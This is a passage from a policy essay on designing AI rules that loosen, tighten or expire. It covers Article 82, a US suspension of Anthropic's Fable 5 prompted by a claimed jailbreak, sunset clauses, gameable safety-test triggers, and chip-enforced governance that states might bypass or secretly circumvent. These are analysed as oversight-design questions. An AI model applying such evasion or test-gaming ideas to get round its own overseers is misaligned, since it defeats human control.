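| Objection period for an EU delegated act | 3 months | 2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| The same period, if extended | 6 months | 4-fold | 1.3-fold |
| The Digital Omnibus | 8 months | 6.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Revising the first US limits on AI chips | 13 months | 20-fold | 1.9-fold |

Both columns describe the same models doing the same tasks, so someone who wants to make legislation look hopelessly slow can choose the first. That column's doubling time is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.7 to 5 months, or between 3-fold and 26-fold growth in eight months. The fast trend was also less than a year old when Jaffe and Sherburn published it, and it may not last.

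None of these figures measures risk. The tasks give quick, clear feedback, unlike much real research. A model that becomes six times as efficient at choosing experiments does not become six times as dangerous, because danger also depends on who can use the model, how good its safeguards are and whether defenders improve too. A small gain may matter more than a large one if it supplies the last missing step in an attack.

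Evidence about a model can become outdated while officials revise a rule. An official who began an eight-month revision when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would be finishing it now, in December. Anthropic released that model's successor in June, and by November its newest model was Mythos 5.2. Tests of Mythos Preview could still show that a rule was needed, but a rule detailing the model's abilities would already be out of date.

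### Three ways to regulate the same surprise

Suppose a company is about to release a model for programmers when its testers discover that the model can break into hospital networks. No rule mentions this ability, so what happens next depends on whether the company or the regulator has to act first.

| Design | Who must act first | Who pays for delay | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed unless listed | Regulator or legislature | People whom the model harms | Officials learn of the danger too late |
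| Banned unless listed | Developer, by applying for permission | People who would benefit from the model | An old permission already covers the new ability |
| General duty to manage serious risk | Developer, by reducing the risk | People whom the model harms, if the developer does too little | The developer and the regulator disagree about what is enough |

#### Allowed unless listed

The company may release the model the next day. To stop it, officials have to learn about the ability, collect evidence and add it to the list. If that takes eight months, hospitals are exposed for that long unless the company voluntarily withholds the model or another law applies. If the company publishes the model's weights in the meantime, officials can't recall them by adding the ability to the list.

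This design also has an advantage, because software companies can start using the model to repair their own systems immediately, without first persuading an official who may understand the danger better than the benefit.

#### Banned unless listed

Here the company has to wait for permission. The hospitals are safer from this model in the meantime, but they may also have to wait for software fixes. Organisations that used Mythos Preview found serious flaws in widely used software, and some of those flaws would have stayed unfixed if a regulator had spent eight months considering an application. If another country allowed a similar model, attackers might get it before defenders did.

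A list of permissions can also allow a dangerous new capability. If a regulator has permitted "coding assistants", the permission may cover a coding assistant that can hack. The regulator never considered hacking, so it didn't give what von Wright would call a strong permission for it, but the company can still rely on the wording. The regulator then has to withdraw or narrow the permission, which may be as slow as adding a ban.

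This problem is worse for general-purpose models than for ordinary products. Anthropic tested Mythos-class models on predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The models did better than specialised ones, though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this task. A regulator who approved such a model for office work would have had little reason to ask about viruses. Granting permissions to specific models, after testing each for a wide range of dangers, would give better protection than granting them to types of product, but the regulator would have to grant far more of them.

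#### A general duty

A general duty requires the developer to manage serious risks even if no rule names them. Britain has placed such a duty on employers since 1974, requiring them to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The EU places a narrower duty of this kind on developers of the largest models, who must reduce systemic risks.

The company in the example would have to deal with the hacking ability as soon as its testers found it, without waiting for anyone to amend a list. In the earlier cost formula, this could cut the time it takes to tighten restrictions from months to days. A duty can cover an unforeseen danger if it is defined by the size of the harm. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework defines catastrophic risk this way, for example as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from one incident, so a cyberattack could qualify as well as a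 biological weapon.

Kolt and colleagues favour open-ended standards because, they argue, detailed rules cannot anticipate everything a complex system will do. They also argue that regulators need to be able to act early, on incomplete information, because a later intervention may no longer work. They compare this with closing borders in a pandemic, which helps much less once the disease has spread.

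A duty to "manage serious risk" leaves it unclear whether a company may release a model with a filter that stops 99 per cent of attacks. A careful company may hold back a useful product, while a careless one may decide that its filter is good enough. The regulator may then have to prove in court that the careless company was wrong, perhaps years after the release. The duty also has to include testing, because it is of little use if the developer doesn't look for the danger.

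In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) object more broadly to regulating general-purpose models directly. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen job applicants, and these uses have so little in common that rules for the model end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A model with no specific task is also harder to test. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate uses and their effects.

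That works well for employers and banks, which regulators can identify and punish, but less well for hacking, which criminals do even though it is already illegal. If a model gives criminals a powerful new tool, regulators can intervene most effectively at the developer, before criminals get it. A general duty therefore seems best suited to a few very serious harms that a model's users cannot be relied on to prevent.

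### Acting without amending the rule

Officials can sometimes stop a dangerous product even though it breaks no rule. Under Article 82 of the EU AI Act, if a national authority evaluates a high-risk system and finds that it complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests, it must require the company to remove the risk and can set a deadline. The authority must also inform the Commission and the other member states. The Commission then consults the company and the states concerned and decides whether the measure was justified.

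Suppose a recruitment system meets every requirement, but its provider discovers that the system can tell from recorded interviews which applicants are pregnant. An authority could order the provider to fix this without waiting for the list of bans to be amended. But the order would not automatically apply to other companies' products, as a new ban on the list would.

Article 82 would not have helped with Mythos Preview, because it covers only high-risk systems and hacking tools are not on the high-risk list. It may also have little to apply to until the first high-risk duties start in December 2027. The Commission has separate powers to demand safeguards for the largest general-purpose models or restrict their sale. The Act also includes a limited power to relax its rules. Under Article 46, authorities can temporarily allow a high-risk system onto the market before it has completed the usual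 assessment, for exceptional reasons such as protecting lives.

#### The order against Fable 5

The United States used a much faster power in June. Officials had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release of its new models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They could not rely on the President's recent executive order on testing AI models, because it was voluntary and deliberately avoided licensing. On 12 June, three days after the release, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States.

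Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening. The government had acted without a new law or a published rule. The order took effect within hours because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or supervised.

An official told Axios that the government had acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The company believed the problem was a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in arguing this, but outsiders couldn't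 check the government's case because officials had not published it.

The suspension also hurt people the government wanted to protect. The order was aimed at foreigners, but American cyber defenders lost access to the models too. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity industry, whose companies had been using the models or hoping to use them.

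The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year made it reasonable to worry about abuse. Nothing in these reports shows that the June order was retaliation, and the jailbreak claim is another possible explanation. But if officials can shut down a product by letter without giving detailed reasons, neither a company that has angered them nor anyone else can easily tell a security measure from a punishment.

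Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Article 82 is closer to this, because it requires an evaluation first and a review by the Commission afterwards. Those steps take time, and if a model is already helping people attack hospitals, even a few weeks may be too long. One compromise is to let officials act first but make them give their evidence to an independent reviewer within days. The reviewer could judge the evidence while it stayed secret from the public.

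The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers began to regain access the next day. A quick reversal limits the harm from a mistaken order, but this one had a condition. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. The government had failed to get a voluntary pause before the release, but after shutting the models down, it could bargain for conditions that no existing rule imposed.

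## Can a rule be written to loosen, tighten or expire by itself?

The US order against Fable 5 ended because officials decided to lift it. Lawmakers who don't trust officials to reconsider a rule can build reconsideration into it. They can give the rule an end date, schedule a review, tie a change to future evidence, or allow changes in only one direction. Officials and legislators are often busy or divided, so the most important feature of each device is what happens to the rule if nobody acts.

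| Device | If nobody acts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause on a ban | The ban ends | Loosening |
| Sunset clause on a permission, if the default is "banned unless allowed" | The activity becomes illegal | Tightening |
| Sunset clause on a permission, if the default is "allowed unless banned" | The activity stays legal, without any conditions the permission contained | None, or loosening |
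| Scheduled review | The rule stays the same | None |
| Automatic trigger | The rule changes when the event occurs | Either |
| Trigger that requires an official finding | The rule stays the same, even if the event has occurred | None |
| Ratchet | The rule stays the same | None |

Lawmakers may not expect the result in the third row. Suppose a law allows companies to sell AI tutors if they delete pupils' data, and the law then expires. If no other law covers AI tutors, companies can still sell them and no longer have to delete the data.

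### Do sunset clauses lead to real reviews?

A sunset clause helps a rule's opponents because the rule ends if legislators do nothing. In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. If 50 senators support a ban on some AI product and 50 oppose it, neither side can pass a bill, so a permanent ban stays in force and a ban with a sunset clause expires.

Congress has sometimes renewed temporary rules without learning much more about them, as it did with the emergency ban on fentanyl-related substances. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance powers an end date, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

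But a deadline can also force a real change. The government had used one of the two remaining powers to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, as Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. When the power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress let it lapse for a day and then restored it without the bulk collection. It expired in 2020 after Congress failed to agree on another renewal. Congress also let the federal ban on some semi-automatic weapons expire in 2004.

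These cases are too few to show how often sunset clauses work. In the clearest success, the deadline gave critics leverage, but the new information came from a leak. For AI, a sunset clause would work better if someone had to collect evidence before the deadline, for example by testing the banned systems in a laboratory.

The length of the term matters too. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215–214 for a package that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws, according to the law firm DLA Piper. This would have been a temporary ban on tightening, but Congress later removed the ban from the bill (LawAI, *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, 2025). A sunset clause that long would have done little to keep the rule up to date, since ten years before the vote nobody had published the design on which today's chatbots are based.

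### Vague triggers and manipulated evidence

A scheduled review, such as the EU's annual review of its bans, can only show legislators that a rule may need changing. With a trigger, the law specifies in advance what will change in response to the evidence.

Lawmakers can make a trigger precise or leave it vague. A ban could end when a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one of 10,000 test conversations, or when the model is "safe". Anyone with the test results can apply the precise version, but it may stop measuring the danger as models and attacks change. The vague version can adapt, but whoever judges whether the model is safe then decides when the ban ends. The EU's legislators avoided this problem by choosing fixed start dates for the high-risk duties instead of dates that depended on a Commission finding.

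A precise trigger also gives companies a target to aim for. Suppose a safety test wrongly passes a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time, and the developer makes ten slightly different versions and needs only one to pass. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A regulator can reduce this risk by counting every attempt and having someone other than the developer run the tests.

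Triggers that tighten a rule have the opposite problem. If new restrictions start after a developer reports three serious incidents, the developer has a reason to stop looking for incidents after the second. A regulator that uses an adaptive speed limit partly avoids this because it relies on its own information rather than the developer's reports, but it still has to be able to get that information.

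### Rules that expire on a chip

A sunset clause in a treaty works only if governments respect it. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe AI chips that would enforce such a clause themselves. Each chip would have a guarantee processor, protected against tampering, that blocks any computation the current rules forbid. The rules would arrive as firmware, the basic software that controls a device.

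Aarne and Petrie's simplest version works as follows:

- A small group of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, must all sign any new rules.
- The rules expire after a set time, perhaps three months, and the chip locks down unless its owner has installed newer ones.
- A smaller share of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current rules.

The term could start at one month, so the approvers can correct early mistakes quickly, and grow longer once the firmware is stable. The approvers could shorten it again if AI began to change faster.

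In a more advanced version, an expired chip would fall back on restrictive baseline rules instead of locking down. The baseline would always allow small-scale computation, so Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. They think it would be very hard to build into early chips.

Unanimity makes it hard to abuse the system, but it also gives a lot of power to one approver. Aarne and Petrie point out that a new restriction has to satisfy the approver most willing to take risks. By the same logic, if the rules start strict, the most cautious approver decides how far to loosen them.

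Aarne and Petrie also consider letting a supermajority make the rules. If an update needed seven of ten votes, a state would need four votes of its own to block it. If it had fewer, the others could pass a rule to slow down a type of chip that only it used. They therefore expect major states to insist on a veto.

#### A deadlock among three approvers

Suppose approvers A, B and C have signed rules that expire on 31 March. In February, researchers discover that a common training method is dangerous. A and B want to forbid it, but new rules need all three signatures and C refuses to sign. Whether the old rules still expire on 31 March depends on how many signatures it takes to extend them.

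| Signatures needed to extend | Who can keep the old rules | Who can make them expire |
|---|---|---|
| One | Any one approver | Only all three together |
| Two | Any two approvers | Any two approvers |
| Three | Only all three together | Any one approver |

If one signature is enough to extend the old rules, C can extend them every three months and keep using the dangerous method, so the expiry date puts no pressure on C to stop.

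If extending the rules takes two approvers, A and B can refuse to do so unless C accepts the restriction. But their own chips would lock down too, so C will believe the threat only if it thinks A and B fear another three months of the dangerous method more than a shutdown. A baseline that kept ordinary AI services running would make the threat more believable, especially from states that do little advanced AI research. Any two approvers could use the same threat to demand money or technology from the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage if it led to greater safety or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits.

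If all three approvers must sign, any one of them can stop every chip. In the worst case, an approver that has secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign, disabling its rivals' chips while it continues to use its own.

Making extensions easy creates a different danger. C could agree to the stricter rules but secretly sign an extension of the old ones and use it in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. Inspectors could require a report from every chip showing which rules it was running, but C might claim that any chips that didn't report had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each approver could keep its signing key in a device that will not sign two conflicting documents, although somebody still has to work out how to build it.

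#### A ratchet that only loosens

Aarne and Petrie also discuss a ratchet under which the rules can only become more permissive. It is fairly easy to build, because the designers only have to leave out the expiry date. Chip owners would then install an update only if it gave them more freedom, so they would not have to fear that a later update might, for example, make their chips report to a foreign government. But nobody could force them to fix a security flaw in the original rules.

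Aarne and Petrie reject this ratchet in many cases because it would rule out the approach they prefer, which is to start with fairly permissive rules and add restrictions if evidence confirms a danger.

They think it could be justified after a major incident that convinced everyone of the danger but left its extent very uncertain. The first rules could forbid all computation above a moderate threshold, and later updates could add exceptions for work found to be safe. This would be less drastic than it sounds because most of the world's chips would be older ones without these controls. Governments could install the restricted chips first in data centres that run approved AI services, then gradually move research onto them after a general pause.

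Even then, nobody could lower the threshold as training methods improved. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this problem but point out that the older chips would cause it anyway.

#### Would states stay in the agreement?

Aarne and Petrie model the choice between keeping the agreement and secretly breaking it. Let V be the value of winning an AI race, compared with a value of 1 for continued cooperation. Let d be the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and q the probability that the first state to cheat would win. If losing is worth nothing, a state should keep the agreement as long as:

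V × (1 − d) × q < 1

With V = 1.5 and d = 0.1, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think that quick detection could keep the chance below that. But if winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, a 56 per cent chance is enough. They also accept that treating defeat by a rival as no better than a global catastrophe makes the agreement look more stable than it may be.

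Chips that enforce rules might make cheating harder but more rewarding, because a state that bypassed the controls would be racing against rivals whose chips were still restricted. If an agreement relied only on inspections, everyone could respond to cheating at once, though this might start a very fast race.

Expiry dates also help against a state that leaves openly. Its chips would lock down within months unless it could bypass the controls or get enough signatures for an extension. This protection fails if one signature is enough, because the departing state could sign for itself.

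### Bans on superintelligence with an exit

Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In October 2025, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories of a public statement calling for a ban on developing it. The statement, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), sets two conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

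Meeting both conditions would not end the ban automatically. The ban is "not lifted before" they are met, so somebody would still have to lift it, and the statement does not name anyone. It also doesn't specify whether a consensus means 60 or 95 per cent of scientists, or who counts as a scientist. Many experts work for companies that would profit from ending the ban, and a minority could keep it in place by continuing to object. This vagueness is reasonable in a short public appeal, but a law would have to specify which body decides and how to measure opinion.

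Senator Bernie Sanders has instead proposed making the exit depend on the government. In March 2026 he introduced the US Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). The moratorium would last until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". Congress can always end a moratorium by passing a law, so this condition adds little protection. It might even weaken the moratorium, because a company could argue in court that some modest safety law had already ended it.

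#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader bill. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. "Permanent" here means that the ban has no end date; a later Congress could still repeal it by an ordinary law.

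The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in the EU. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system publicly.

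| Part of the bill | Who can loosen it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Congress | The ban stays |
| Pause on advanced AI | The department, by hiring staff and setting rules | The pause continues |
| Approval system after the pause | The department, by approving companies and systems | Systems without approval stay banned |

The bill requires action for each stage of loosening. But the pause would end when the department was ready, even if the technology was not yet safe. A President who opposed the pause could quickly fill the department with people who would write lenient rules, and one who supported it could prolong it by leaving posts empty. "Fully staffed" is also a strange test, because large organisations nearly always have some vacancies.

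The department would have more room to tighten, because the bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, explains that these include any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. According to Reason, the sponsors have said that today's models can automate research, so the bill would ban systems that already exist.

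This is a serious problem for a rule that threatens people with prison. If the sponsors want to stop current models, the precursor ban would take effect immediately instead of giving an early warning. Engineers would also struggle to know which characteristics "could lead to" superintelligence until somebody had built it. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. Reason points out that the present bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

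The main definition seems to have changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Stan describes the bill they later introduced as covering systems that beat human performance in most tasks. An AI that matched people across many tasks without beating them at most would meet the earlier definition but not the later one.

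The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and could accept a pause, even one lasting years. But he opposed a permanent ban by one country alone in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the US government to seek international agreements, though the domestic ban would not wait for them. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill has little chance in the present Republican-controlled Congress.

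A British bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, defines the danger differently. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that the bill would ban systems that can seriously damage national security by subverting or displacing human authorities. A model that outperformed people at most tasks would not meet this definition unless it also had that ability. But testing whether a model could subvert a government may be harder than testing whether it can pass an exam. The bill would also oblige the government to seek a global ban, although private members' bills like this one rarely become law.

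### Changing a threshold in a treaty

Researchers have drafted international bans with similar exit conditions. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose that countries led by the United States and China halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would restrict the most powerful systems until experts and policymakers are confident that developers can build them safely.

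Both exits depend on a judgment about safety, which is closer to the ban's purpose than whether a department has filled its posts. But rival governments would have to make that judgment together. A country leading in AI might want to keep the ban to protect its position, or end it to profit from its lead, and could find experts to support either choice.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the drafters would accept a long delay because they think building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe. If they are right, the harm from lifting the ban too early would be irreversible, while lifting it too late would only postpone the benefits. Someone who thinks the danger is small, or that superintelligence would soon cure major diseases, would weigh the two mistakes differently.

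A treaty that limits training compute needs a way to lower the limit as training methods improve. Under general treaty law, an amendment binds only the countries that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Without its own amendment procedure, the limit could not be raised or lowered for every country unless they all accepted the change.

The Montreal Protocol solved part of this problem by letting members adjust existing limits without a full amendment. An AI treaty could go further and let a technical body lower the compute threshold for 90 days, after which the old threshold would return unless the members voted to keep the new one. Raising the threshold would always take a vote. The body could respond to a sudden discovery, and the members would not be stuck with its mistakes. But if the members deadlocked, the restriction would end even if the discovery was real.

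Drafters could also split the rules across several treaties, making a compute threshold easy to adjust while keeping the basic ban on superintelligence hard to change. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says governments would probably use several treaties instead of one.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of the models for the 2023 draft, shows the risks of both expiry and withdrawal clauses. It took effect in 1970 and required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Countries without nuclear weapons used the decision to win new promises on disarmament, but they gave up the chance to threaten non-renewal again. The treaty also lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and North Korea announced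 its withdrawal in 2003. A country leaving an AI treaty could do a lot in three months if it already had the chips.

### A ban that Congress lifts case by case

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has proposed a standing ban for the narrower purpose of controlling how the US government uses AI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly prompted its paper, *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, which argues that Congress cannot foresee every choice in designing a government AI system, but should not simply trust the executive branch to make those choices well.

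Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military operations. It would then ban AI from them by default. To use a particular system, the President would send Congress a detailed proposal covering the system's safeguards, test results, users and permitted modifications. After negotiations, Congress could pass an ordinary law allowing only that system.

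LawAI compares this to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. One official can do limited damage alone, and subordinates may refuse illegal orders, but a single AI system might eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy. For example, a system that searched all the government's data for possible crimes could catch many criminals, but it could also investigate a President's opponents while ignoring the President's friends.

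LawAI would not require individual approval for narrow AI systems that are unlikely to replace many officials, and would let agencies develop and test new systems freely. It recognises that an agency might abuse this freedom by calling a real deployment a test. If police tested an AI investigator on 10,000 real suspects, for example, those suspects would face much the same risks as in a deployment.

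#### Approval is easier to give than to take back

The default ban makes inaction safe only until Congress grants an exception. Suppose Congress approves an AI system for prosecutors, with no end date, and later discovers that it is biased, but the President wants to keep using it. Congress would have to pass another law to withdraw the approval. If the President vetoed that law, an override would take two thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. The original approval, which the President wanted, would have taken only ordinary majorities and usually 60 votes to end debate in the Senate.

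A sunset clause would reverse this. If the approval expired after two years, the President would have to persuade Congress to renew it, and a deadlock would restore the ban. LawAI recommends sunset clauses for particularly risky cases, along with conditions that cancel the approval if the government breaks them. Because vetoes are so hard to override, there is a good argument for putting an end date on nearly every approval. Somebody, preferably not the agency using the system, would also need the power to decide that the government had broken a condition.

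The executive branch would produce much of the evidence, so it could choose favourable tests or leave out bad results. LawAI therefore proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with its own experts. The majority and minority parties would each have staff there, some with clearance to examine secret systems. The office would still depend partly on outside evaluations, but it could check their methods and let members of Congress try the systems themselves.

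LawAI considers gridlock the strongest objection, since Congress might reject useful systems for partisan reasons or never vote on them. LawAI replies that automating the executive branch without closer oversight would be disastrous, and notes that early Congresses set even soldiers' daily rations. That reply is more convincing for systems that could imprison people than for routine office work, which the proposal mostly doesn't cover.

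The speed of AI development is harder to deal with. If Congress takes eight months to approve a system, better models may be available by then. LawAI would let Congress allow some modifications in advance, such as security improvements, and forbid others, such as riskier uses. But letting the agency replace the underlying model could extend the approval to abilities that Congress never examined, while forbidding replacement could leave prosecutors with an outdated system that makes more mistakes than its successor. Congress could allow a replacement only after it passed the original tests, though those tests might miss a new danger.
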